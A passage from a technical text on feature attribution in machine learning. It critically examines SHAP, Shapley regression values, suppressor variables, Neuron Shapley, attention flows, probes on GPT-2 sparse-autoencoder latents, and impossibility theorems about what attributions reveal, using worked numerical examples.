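For example, a model might predict house prices in thousands of dollars as 50, plus 2 for every square metre of floor area, minus 1 for every year of the building's age. The average house has 80 square metres and is 30 years old, so the average prediction is 180. For a 20-year-old house with 100 square metres, the model predicts 230. The attribution is $2 \times 20 = 40$ for floor area and $-1 \times (-10) = 10$ for age. Dividing these by the house's differences from the average, 20 and −10, gives the two coefficients, 2 and −1.

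Age has a positive attribution here although its coefficient is negative, because the house is newer than average. For a house of the average age, 30 years, age would get an attribution of zero, and we would need another house to find its coefficient. Changing a feature's unit of measurement also changes its coefficient but not its attribution. If we measure floor area in square feet instead of square metres, its coefficient falls from 2 to about 0.19, but its attribution is still 40.

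Lundberg and Lee print this result with a small error. They give the base value $\phi_0$ as the model's intercept $b$, which is 50 in the example. The attributions add up to 50, so the explanation would give 100 for a house that the model puts at 230. Completeness requires

$$\phi_0 = b + \sum_j w_j\,E[X_j]$$

which is 180. The two versions agree if every feature has a mean of zero.

Dividing conditional SHAP values by the feature values doesn't recover the coefficients. In the earlier example with $f = x_1$ and a correlation of 0.8, the coefficients are 1 and 0, but the division gives 0.6 and 0.4 at the input (1, 1) and 1.4 and 0.4 at (1, −1).

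For a non-linear model, the ratio of a feature's attribution to its distance from the mean is an average slope between the reference data and the input. If $f = x^2$ and $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the attribution is $x^2 - 1$. The ratio is then 1.5 at $x = 2$, 0 at $x = 1$ and −1.5 at $x = 0.5$, although the curve rises at all three points. DeepSHAP passes such ratios back through a network as multipliers, but they describe one input and are not parameters of the network.

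### Dividing R² among correlated predictors

Lipovetsky and Conklin apply the Shapley value to regression. Their value function assigns each coalition of features the $R^2$ of a regression fitted to only those features, where $R^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. The resulting attributions are called Shapley regression values.

Take two predictors whose correlations with the outcome are 0.6 and 0.5, and whose correlation with each other is 0.8. All three variables have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The coefficients of the regression on both predictors are

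$$\beta_1 = \frac{0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.556, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.056$$

On its own, the first predictor explains $0.6^2 = 0.36$ of the variance and the second explains $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Together they explain 0.361. So the first predictor adds 0.36 if it enters first and 0.111 if it enters second, an average of 0.236. The second predictor adds 0.25 if it enters first and 0.001 if it enters second, an average of 0.126.

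Lundberg and Lee instead describe Shapley regression values as a way to divide a single prediction. They compare the retrained models' outputs for one input rather than the models' $R^2$. For a person one standard deviation above average on both predictors, the two single-predictor regressions predict 0.6 and 0.5, and the full regression predicts 0.611. The table compares the results.

| | First predictor | Second predictor |
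| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient | 0.556 | 0.056 |
| Marginal SHAP value at (1, 1) | 0.556 | 0.056 |
| Attribution by retraining at (1, 1) | 0.356 | 0.256 |
| Share of $R^2$ | 0.236 | 0.126 |

The first predictor appears ten times as important as the second in the top two rows and less than twice as important in the bottom one. The top rows describe the fitted equation, which depends little on the second predictor. The bottom row also reflects that the second predictor would be a fair substitute if the first were unavailable.

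The shares of $R^2$ are also more stable than the coefficients. If the second predictor's correlation with the outcome were 0.45 instead of 0.5, a difference that could easily arise by chance in a small sample, its coefficient would change sign, from 0.056 to −0.083, but its share of $R^2$ would fall only from 0.126 to 0.103. The shares can't be negative, because adding a predictor to a least-squares regression never lowers $R^2$ on the data used to fit it.

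An older way to divide $R^2$ multiplies each coefficient by the predictor's correlation with the outcome. These products add up to $R^2$, but the second predictor, with its correlation of 0.45, gets −0.038 even though it alone explains a fifth of the variance.

### Suppressor variables

A predictor can have a large coefficient without being related to the outcome. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned brain researchers about this problem, using the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a cognitive function originates before deciding where to remove brain tissue. If a model predicts mental states from brain signals, a large weight on one signal doesn't show that the function originates there, because that signal may only help the model cancel noise in other signals. A variable that improves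 predictions this way, without being informative itself, is called a suppressor.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A model given a patient's age can subtract the normal blood pressure for that age and so detect the disease more accurately.

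For example, let $z$ be 1 for patients with the disease and −1 for others, and let $a$ be 1 for older patients and −1 for younger ones. All four combinations are equally common, so $z$ and $a$ are independent. The blood-pressure reading, measured from its average, is $z + a$. The model predicts $z$ perfectly by subtracting $a$ from the reading, so its weights are 1 for the reading and −1 for age, even though age alone does not help predict $z$.

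| Patient | Reading | Prediction | Marginal SHAP: reading, age | Conditional SHAP: reading, age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older, with disease | 2 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Younger, with disease | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Older, without disease | 0 | −1 | 0, −1 | −½, −½ |
| Younger, without disease | −2 | −1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |

The younger patient with the disease has an average reading, which is high for their age. The marginal attribution gives all the credit for the diagnosis to age, although age is unrelated to the disease. The conditional attributions divide the credit equally between age and the reading. For the older patient with the disease, they give age no credit, because a reading of 2 determines the diagnosis on its own.

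Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a similar problem with normally distributed noise in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The best linear model gives the suppressor a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ relative to the informative feature, where $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. If $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ is three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's, with the opposite sign. Looking only at the features with the largest attributions therefore doesn't solve the problem. Both versions of SHAP gave the suppressor non-zero attributions, as did LIME, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when a feature's values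 are shuffled.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) used artificial data in which the informative features were known, and found that many popular explanation methods performed poorly when suppressors were present.

The 2014 paper proposes replacing the weights with activation patterns, which are the covariances between each feature and the model's output. In the blood-pressure example, the pattern is 1 for the reading and 0 for age. Brain researchers still use this method. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for instance, applies it to models that predict behaviour from connections between brain regions.

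However, the pattern contains little information about the model. For a linear regression fitted by least squares, each feature's covariance with the prediction equals its covariance with the outcome. In the example with two correlated predictors, the pattern is therefore 0.6 and 0.5, which are the correlations we started with and could have calculated without fitting a model.

Wilming and colleagues also report that Shapley values based on $R^2$ assign zero to a suppressor, but this holds only for a version without retraining. That version gives each feature its coefficient times its correlation with the outcome, an older way of dividing $R^2$ that can give useful predictors negative shares. With retraining, as Lipovetsky and Conklin intended, the suppressor gets credit. The blood-pressure reading alone explains half of the variance, age alone explains none, and the two together explain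 all of it. Age adds nothing if it enters first and ½ if it enters second, so its share is the average of the two, ¼.

Whether such credit is a mistake depends on what we want an attribution to describe. Haufe and colleagues think a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, because people use attributions to check models against expert knowledge, make discoveries and choose interventions. For example, a doctor who knows that age is unrelated to a disease might reject an excellent model after seeing that its diagnosis depends on age.

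They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all. In the example, a patient who moved from the younger group to the older one would have a higher reading as well as a higher age, and the two changes would cancel. The prediction is statistically independent of age. But if a clerk enters the wrong age with the correct reading, the prediction changes by 2. Marginal SHAP values describe this second kind of change. The credit they give to age is correct for that purpose, but it doesn't show that age predicts the disease. We need the training data as well as the model to tell an informative feature from a suppressor, because the same weights of 1 and −1 on two independent inputs would mean that both carried information.

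### Filters as players

The players in a Shapley calculation can also be parts of the model itself. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) treats the filters in image classifiers as players. A filter is a unit that responds to a particular pattern, such as vertical stripes, wherever it appears in an image. Inception-v3, the larger of the paper's two networks, has 17,216 filters.

The value of a coalition of filters is the network's performance with all other filters removed. Performance can mean overall accuracy, accuracy on one type of image or any other score. To remove a filter, Ghorbani and Zou fix its output at its average over a set of validation images. The filter then carries no information about the current image, but the later layers still receive a signal of the usual size. They don't retrain the network for each coalition because that would take far too long.

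The choice of replacement matters as much here as it does for missing features. A filter that always outputs 5 works like a constant term in the next layer. Fixing its output at the average changes nothing, so its Shapley value is zero, but replacing its output with zero could ruin the network's predictions. Fixing thousands of filters at their averages also creates internal activity that never arises in normal use.

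The estimator works as follows:

1. Start with the complete network and remove filters one at a time in random order.
2. Record how much performance falls with each removal.
3. Stop when performance drops below a threshold, and give the filters not yet removed a contribution of zero for this run.
4. Repeat with new random orders, and keep a confidence interval for each filter's average contribution.
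5. Once it is clear whether a filter belongs among the 100 most important, stop sampling it.

Stopping early and dropping settled filters each reduced the computation by roughly a factor of ten. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000, and the ranking nearly matched the slower method's (rank correlation of 0.988).

Stopping early also affects what the values measure. If a network needed all of 30 particular filters to work, removing filters in random order would reach the first of those 30 after about 3% of all the filters, on average. Most of the recorded drops would then come from nearly complete networks, so the values would carry little information about how the filters work in small groups.

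Inception-v3 depended heavily on a few filters. Removing the ten with the highest Shapley values lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Each of the four image types that Ghorbani and Zou present also had its own critical filters. Removing 40 of a type's critical filters sharply reduced the network's ability to recognise that type but left its overall accuracy intact. One of the filters critical for zebras responded to diagonal stripes.

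They also used the values to repair networks. SqueezeNet, trained to classify the gender of faces, was right for only 54.7% of Black women in a data set balanced by gender and skin colour. Removing the filters with the most negative contributions to accuracy on that data set raised this to 81.9%. In another experiment, an attacker altered images imperceptibly to make Inception-v3 misclassify them. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, though an attacker who knew which filters were gone could still design a new attack.

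The table compares these results with neuron conductance, a method that extends Integrated Gradients to the units inside a network.

| Test | Neuron Shapley | Neuron conductance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to guessing | 30 | About 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Average accuracy on the balanced faces after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
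| Filters removed to stop the attack | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images afterwards (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

These comparisons somewhat favour Neuron Shapley, because they test the damage from removing filters, which is also what its value function measures. They are still good evidence for anyone who wants to find filters to remove, but weaker evidence about what a filter does in the intact network.

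*Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) treats the individual units of a network as players and measures the model's loss (its training error) instead of its accuracy. It calls a unit "excitable" if its Shapley value exceeds a threshold, and uses the excitable units to test the network for errors.

### Redundant parts and pruning

Removing parts one at a time takes much less computation than calculating Shapley values. But Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) point out in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that this method gives redundant parts a score of zero, as in the OR example. With $n$ parts, the effect of removing a part from the complete network has a weight of only $1/n$ in that part's Shapley value. The remaining weight goes to the part's effects in smaller coalitions.

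Shapley values aren't necessarily the better guide to pruning, which means deleting parts of a network to make it smaller. According to Ghorbani and Zou, Stier and colleagues had already explored pruning with Shapley values on relatively small models in 2018. Suppose a network has three parts, A, B and C. Either A or B is enough to add 60 percentage points of accuracy, and C adds another 20 by itself.

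| Part | Effect of removing it alone | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 20 |

C has the lowest Shapley value, but the network loses 20 points when C is deleted and none when A is deleted. Single removals can also mislead if we delete every part that scores zero, because the network loses 60 points without both A and B. It is sensible to delete one part, recalculate, and then choose the next. Single removals work well here because they measure exactly the loss from the next deletion.

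Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also ask whether attention weights could be Shapley values. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses these weights to set how much information each token takes from each of the others. It computes them anew for every text, so they are not learned parameters, but people often read them as explanations.

Any list of numbers consists of Shapley values for the game in which a coalition is worth the sum of its members' numbers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's conclusion that no game has attention weights as its Shapley values, except in trivial cases, is therefore too strong as stated. Their proof rules this game out by assuming that a coalition's worth is the total attention paid within it, and that the attention is redistributed among the remaining tokens when one is missing.

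"Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations" proves that, within one layer, attention flows are the Shapley values of a game in which a coalition's worth is the total flow through its tokens. Attention flow treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow through each token. But the paper calculates the flow only once, for the whole network, so removing one token doesn't affect the flow through the others. Each token's Shapley value is therefore just its flow, and adds no information. As the paper acknowledges, the total flow also doesn't measure whether the prediction is correct. To learn how much the tokens matter to the prediction, we would still have to define a coalition's worth by the model's output.

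### Attribution over components of the weights

Filters and units are parts defined by the network's architecture, and one unit may take part in several unrelated computations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which tries to find better parts by splitting the network's weights into parameter components. Each component has a value for every weight in the network, and the components sum to the original weights.

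The method learns the components in a training process. For each input, it does the following:

1. Estimate how much each component matters to the output, using gradients.
2. Keep the $k$ components with the highest attributions and switch off the others.
3. Adjust the components so that the reduced network's output comes closer to the original's.
4. Penalise active components that are more complicated than necessary.

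For the third step, the method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\bigl(f_{\theta^*}(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\bigr)$$

where $f_{\theta^*}$ is the original network, $f_{\kappa(x)}$ is the network with only the selected components, and $D$ measures the difference between their outputs. The penalty in the fourth step is the sum of the ranks of the active components' weight matrices. A matrix of low rank responds to only a few directions in its input, so a low total favours components that do something simple in few layers. The aim is a set of components that describes the network's computation on each input as briefly as possible.

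SHAP and Neuron Shapley assign numbers to parts chosen beforehand. Here the attributions help determine the parts, so a wrong attribution can lead to wrong parts as well as a wrong explanation.

Gradients are quick to compute but can give redundant components no credit. Suppose two components contribute $p$ and $q$ to an output of $\min(1,\, p + q)$. If both contribute 1, a small change in either has no effect, so both get zero attribution and the method may leave both out of the $k$ components it keeps. Shapley values would divide the credit between them. But with 100 components, the sample size suggested earlier for KernelSHAP would require running the network 4,000 times for every input at every training step. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* allows other attribution methods in place of gradients.

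### SHAP values of a probe on SAE latents

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. SHAP values computed for a probe explain the probe, and they describe the network only to the extent that the network uses the same information in the same way. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested how far such values describe the network in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters.

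The study passed single-sentence film reviews through the model and used a sparse autoencoder to split one layer's activity into 32,768 latents. A linear probe, which was a logistic regression on these latents, correctly predicted whether a review was positive 76.1% of the time. A second probe, a small neural network, reached 73.5% using only the 116 latents that had non-zero weights in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of reviews.

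The study measured what each of the 116 latents does in GPT-2 by steering it, which meant increasing the latent's activity at the last token and running the rest of the model. The effect was the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows rank correlations between these effects and each method's scores, averaged over reviews. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

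| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe: SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear probe: weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural probe: SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural probe: Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural probe: gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Like the linear probe's SHAP values, the neural probe's gave some indication of the size of the effects but none of their direction. Steering at every token instead of only the last gave a similar pattern for the linear probe. Its SHAP values had a correlation of 0.241 with the size of the effects, and its weights had a correlation of 0.356 with their direction.

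The evidence is weaker than the asterisks suggest. When the study repeated the test with ten random samples of 20 latents, the averages were close to those in the table (0.264 for SHAP on size and 0.320 for the weights on direction), but none of the individual tests was significant after correction. The study also counts four significant results out of eight for the linear probe. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are identical for a linear model, so three of the four are the same result, leaving two distinct significant results out of four.

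The missing direction probably comes from the averaging. A latent's SHAP value for one review is its weight times the difference between its activity and the average activity in 100 reference reviews. Averaged over 2,000 other reviews, this becomes

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\text{average over the 2,000 reviews} - \text{average over the 100 references})$$

Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the two averages differ only by chance. If a latent's activity has a standard deviation of 1, the difference is typically about 0.1 in either direction. The sign of $\Phi_j$ is then the sign of the weight multiplied by a random sign, which removes the weight's information about direction. The size of $\Phi_j$ still tends to be larger for latents with large weights and variable activity, which could explain why SHAP did better on size than the weights alone.

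If the reference data resemble the data being explained, ranking features by their average signed SHAP values is unreliable for any model, because positive and negative values cancel. Averaging the absolute values avoids the cancellation but discards whether a feature raised or lowered the predictions.

The study's results for individual reviews fit this explanation. For each of 100 reviews, it switched off latents one at a time and compared the effects with the SHAP values for that review (local) and with the averages (global). Switching off an inactive latent has no effect, so the fairest comparison covers only the active ones.

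| Active latents only | Local SHAP | Global SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, size | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear probe, direction | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural probe, size | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Neural probe, direction | 0.094 | −0.438 |

An active latent is usually above its average, so in the linear probe its local SHAP value normally has the same sign as its weight. This would explain why the local values keep some information about direction. The correlations for the global values are negative, which may mean that averaging reverses the direction, and the study reports tiny p-values for the gap between local and global values. But those p-values don't account for the fact that all 100 reviews use the same global scores, based on the same 100 references. If chance gave many latents the wrong sign, the error would recur in every review. Repeating the calculation with other reference reviews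 would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

The study also didn't test whether SHAP describes the probe faithfully. SHAP values are exact for a linear model, and raising a latent by some amount changes the linear probe's output by exactly the latent's weight times that amount. The study measured effects on GPT-2's next-word predictions, which are a different function. A latent can help the probe identify positive reviews without influencing those predictions. The correlation of 0.256 therefore reflects differences between the probe and GPT-2 as well as any shortcoming of SHAP.

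Agreement between methods didn't help identify the latents that mattered. For the neural probe, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but no more than 0.28 with the measured effects. All three methods explain the same probe by comparing the same activity with the same references, so the probe's errors can easily affect all three.

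In a final experiment, the study edited sentences so that the cause of the change in sentiment was known. After it added a short clause such as "it was wonderful", local SHAP values ranked a latent whose activity had changed above an unchanged one 79% of the time. After it deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the figure was 52%, about chance, although GPT-2's word preference shifted in the expected direction in 77% of the sentences. The study suggests that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents. SHAP may also give small attributions to latents that have just switched off, because latents are inactive about 87% of the time and so these are close to their average activity.

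## What can and cannot be inferred from an attribution

For the one-feature model $f(x) = x^2$, with reference data spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average output is ⅓. Because there is only one feature, completeness alone fixes its attribution as the prediction minus the average, $x^2 - \tfrac13$.

| Input | Prediction | Attribution | Slope of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.577 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.15 |
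| −0.9 | 0.81 | +0.48 | −1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.24 | 0.6 |

At $x = 0.577$ the attribution is zero, but raising $x$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.125. At $x = -0.9$ the attribution is positive, but raising $x$ lowers the output. Both attributions are correct, because an attribution compares the prediction with the average over the reference data, while the slope describes how the output changes when the input changes.

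A Shapley value close to zero doesn't imply that a feature has no effect on the outcome, for the reason shown in the first row of the table, but people often read attributions this way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a *Nature* study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

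### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues consider every possible way to infer a model's behaviour from its attributions. Suppose a user knows the attributions at an input $x$ and wants to know how the output changes as feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ in either direction. The user compares two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" (the null hypothesis) and "the output falls" (the alternative). A test is any rule that turns the attributions into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. The rule may depend on the input, the reference data and the type of model, but it can't involve running the model on other inputs.

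Two numbers measure how good a test is. Its specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when that is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models that fit the description. For a rich enough class of models and any attribution method that is complete and linear, the theorem states that

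$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin does equally well, since it gives ½ for both. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP values are complete and linear. Conditional SHAP values aren't linear when features are correlated, because they can assign nonzero attributions to features that the model doesn't use. They are no safer, since the $x^2$ example applies to them too.

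The theorem assumes that the reference data include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to contain a model that combines any given behaviour inside the neighbourhood with any continuous function made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

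To see how the proof works, compare $p(x) = x$ with

$$q(x) = 1 + 3x - 4\max(0, x)$$

again with reference data spread evenly between −1 and 1. For positive inputs, $q(x) = 1 - x$. Both models average 0 and both predict 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, so the attribution is 0.5 in both cases. But $p$ rises there and $q$ falls. A test that sees only the attribution has to reject with the same probability $\tau$ for both models, so its sensitivity is at most $\tau$ and its specificity at most $1 - \tau$.

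For any two behaviours near an input, the general proof builds a pair of models that have those behaviours but the same attribution. Each model depends on feature $j$ alone, so by linearity and completeness its attribution equals the prediction minus the average prediction. Changing the model far from the input shifts that average, so the attribution can be set to any value. Models that behave identically near an input can also have different attributions. For example, $x$ and $|x|$ are equal for all positive inputs, but their attributions at 0.5 are 0.5 and 0 because their averages are 0 and 0.5.

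So a user can't tell from SHAP values alone whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature to get a loan (a question known as recourse), or whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem rules out a guarantee that such readings are correct for users who know only that their model belongs to a rich class, but it doesn't imply that every reading is wrong for every model.

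### Worst cases and typical cases

The counterexamples can be simple, since a network with one hidden unit and a direct connection from the input can compute $q$. The worst case may still be rare, because training doesn't produce arbitrary models.

Bilodeau and colleagues also average over a simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. With $n = 2$ and our evenly spread reference data, the attribution at $x = 1$ is $\tfrac23 a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 1.5, which happens 24% of the time. For reference data spread more widely around zero, the sign is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Real models aren't trained by drawing $a$ at random, so this shows only that the failures don't depend on a few carefully chosen functions.

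Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, which come closer to practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three were image collections. For 20 test inputs per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether the attributions could predict two things: whether the output was higher on average after an increase than after a decrease, and whether the feature moved the output more than 80% of features do.

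SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. LIME, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs) did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

The recourse result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because the test took a large positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. That inference is invalid even for a linear model, such as the one for house prices, because the attribution's sign also depends on whether the feature is above or below its average. For a linear model, dividing each attribution by the feature's value minus its average would have given the right answer.

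This may also explain why Integrated Gradients usually did better when the reference input had every feature at its minimum instead of at zero, which was the average after rescaling. No input lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the attribution then has the same sign as the coefficient. The experiment is still a fair test of a common practice, because Bilodeau and colleagues cite published studies in which researchers read attributions this way. For images, they treated each pixel as a feature. Changing one pixel rarely changes a prediction much, so the poor results on images may not carry over to larger patches.

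They also argue that the gradient is more reliable than SHAP for questions about very small changes to the input. This is true for any one model if the change is small enough. Their formal statement is stronger, because it uses one neighbourhood size for a whole class of models. That can't hold for all differentiable models, since a function can be flat at the input and still rise steeply within any distance chosen in advance.

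### Asking the model directly

A user who wants to know how changing an input would affect a prediction can change the input and run the model again. For example, one call to the model is enough to find out whether an applicant would get the loan with an income of \$35,000 instead of \$30,000.

Checking a whole range of values takes more model calls and requires assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and we want to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01. The feature must move at least 0.01 to change the output that much, so if this happens, at least one of three queries spaced evenly across the range will show at least part of that change.

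The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels covered by a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random queries detect a change of this size more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. By comparison, computing exact SHAP values for ten features with 100 reference rows takes 102,400 model calls. Bilodeau and colleagues also say that knowing the model obeys the same limit on how fast its output can change doesn't make the attributions reliable, because models that obey it can still form misleading pairs.

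### How much the type of model matters

If we know that a model is linear, one set of attributions can be enough to determine it completely. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study the limits of this in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They assume the user starts out knowing only that the model belongs to a given class of models and what it predicts at the input. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that are still possible.

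Their measure of complexity is how well the set can fit random labels. Draw $n$ inputs $x_i$ at random, give each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the set $\mathcal{F}$ that matches the labels best:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{n}\,E\Bigl[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}}\bigl(\sigma_1\,g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n\,g(x_n)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

An explanation is informative if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set of functions that remain possible. For linear models, the prediction and the gradient together leave only one possible function, so the complexity drops to zero and the gradient is informative. An explanation that repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but not informative, because it rules out no functions beyond those the prediction already excludes.

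Günther and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP values are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that input. If the features are continuous, randomly drawn inputs almost never share a value with it. A deep tree can therefore put each randomly drawn input in its own tiny leaf, fit any labels there, and still have the required SHAP values.

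For trees with a fixed maximum depth $K$, SHAP values are informative if the number of sample points $n$ is large enough. By completeness, they reveal the tree's average output. A tree that needs all $2^K$ leaves to fit the labels has no spare leaf for adjusting that average, so the SHAP values rule out some trees that would otherwise fit. The proof uses at least $2^K$ sample points, which is 64 for a depth of 6 but more than a million for a depth of 20. The proof covers only single trees and doesn't show how large the drop in complexity is, so it gives little guidance on an ensemble of 1,000 trees.

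Whether an attribution is informative also depends on the data. Suppose two features are always equal, and we know that the model is constant on each cell of a grid and has an average output of zero. Marginal SHAP values are then uninformative, because the model can take any values on the cells where the two features differ, and those values affect the attributions but no real prediction.

Similarly, gradients are informative when the function's slope is limited and can't change quickly. They aren't informative for differentiable functions in general, even those that stay within a tiny distance of a straight line, because such functions can still wiggle around it.

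Günther and colleagues go too far when they conclude that, for black-box models such as deep networks and random forests, these explanations don't provide "any tangible information whatsoever" about the function. One of their own results concerns generalised additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions. In such a model, the marginal SHAP value of a feature is exactly its function's output minus that function's average. If the functions are trees of unlimited depth, the SHAP values still count as not informative, because they don't help to predict the model's outputs for other inputs. But they completely and correctly answer someone who asks how a particular applicant's score breaks down.

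The theorems also apply only to a single explanation. With an additive model, we can explain many inputs and plot a feature's attributions against its values. The plot reproduces the feature's function up to a constant. For $x^2$, it shows $x^2 - \tfrac13$, and we can read the slope from it. Interactions between features scatter the points and make the slope harder to read.

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers supply more than one number per feature. A developer could state how quickly the model's output can change, or guarantee that the explanation varies only slowly within a certain distance of the input. They prove that such a guarantee makes gradients informative for models with limited slopes. They find it hard to imagine that, without such additions, current methods would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an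 explanation.

### Irrelevant features with large attributions

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-workers argue that SHAP can rank features that have nothing to do with a prediction above the features that determine it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) defines relevance using logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be removed without losing this guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation.

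For (1 OR 1), either input guarantees the result, so there are two abductive explanations with one feature each. For (1 AND 1), the only abductive explanation contains both inputs. Contrastive explanations are instead the smallest sets of features whose values we have to change to get another prediction. For OR, we have to change both inputs, and for AND, either one is enough. A feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one, so the two definitions agree on which features are relevant.

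Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate the problem with a small classifier. Its features $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be 0 or 1, and $x_3$ can be 0, 1 or 2. The classes are 0, 1, 4 and 7. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is 0 except for two inputs, one with $x_2 = 1$, which gives 7, and one with $x_2 = 0$, which gives 4. Neither of these two inputs has $x_3 = 2$.

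We want to explain the output of 1 at (1, 1, 2), with all 12 inputs equally likely.

| Known features | Average output |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17/12 |
| $x_1$, alone or with others | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 5/3 |
| $x_3$ | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 1/2 |

The marginal contributions in each order are:

| Order of arrival | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | −5/12 | 0 | 0 |
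| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | −5/12 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | −2/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | −7/6 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1/2 | 0 | −11/12 |
| $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 1/2 | 0 | −11/12 |
| Average | 0 | 1/12 | −1/2 |

Only $x_1$ is relevant, because changing the other two features cannot alter the output while $x_1$ stays at 1. Yet $x_1$ gets an attribution of zero, and the irrelevant $x_3$ gets the largest. The attribution of $x_1$ is zero because knowing that $x_1 = 1$ rules out both the high outputs of 4 and 7 and the low output of 0, and the two effects cancel.

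The problem arises partly because the calculation averages class labels, which are names rather than amounts. SHAP users normally explain the score for one class. If we explain whether the output is class 1, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the average is 1 whenever $x_1$ is known and ½ otherwise. The attributions become (½, 0, 0), which agrees with the logical analysis.

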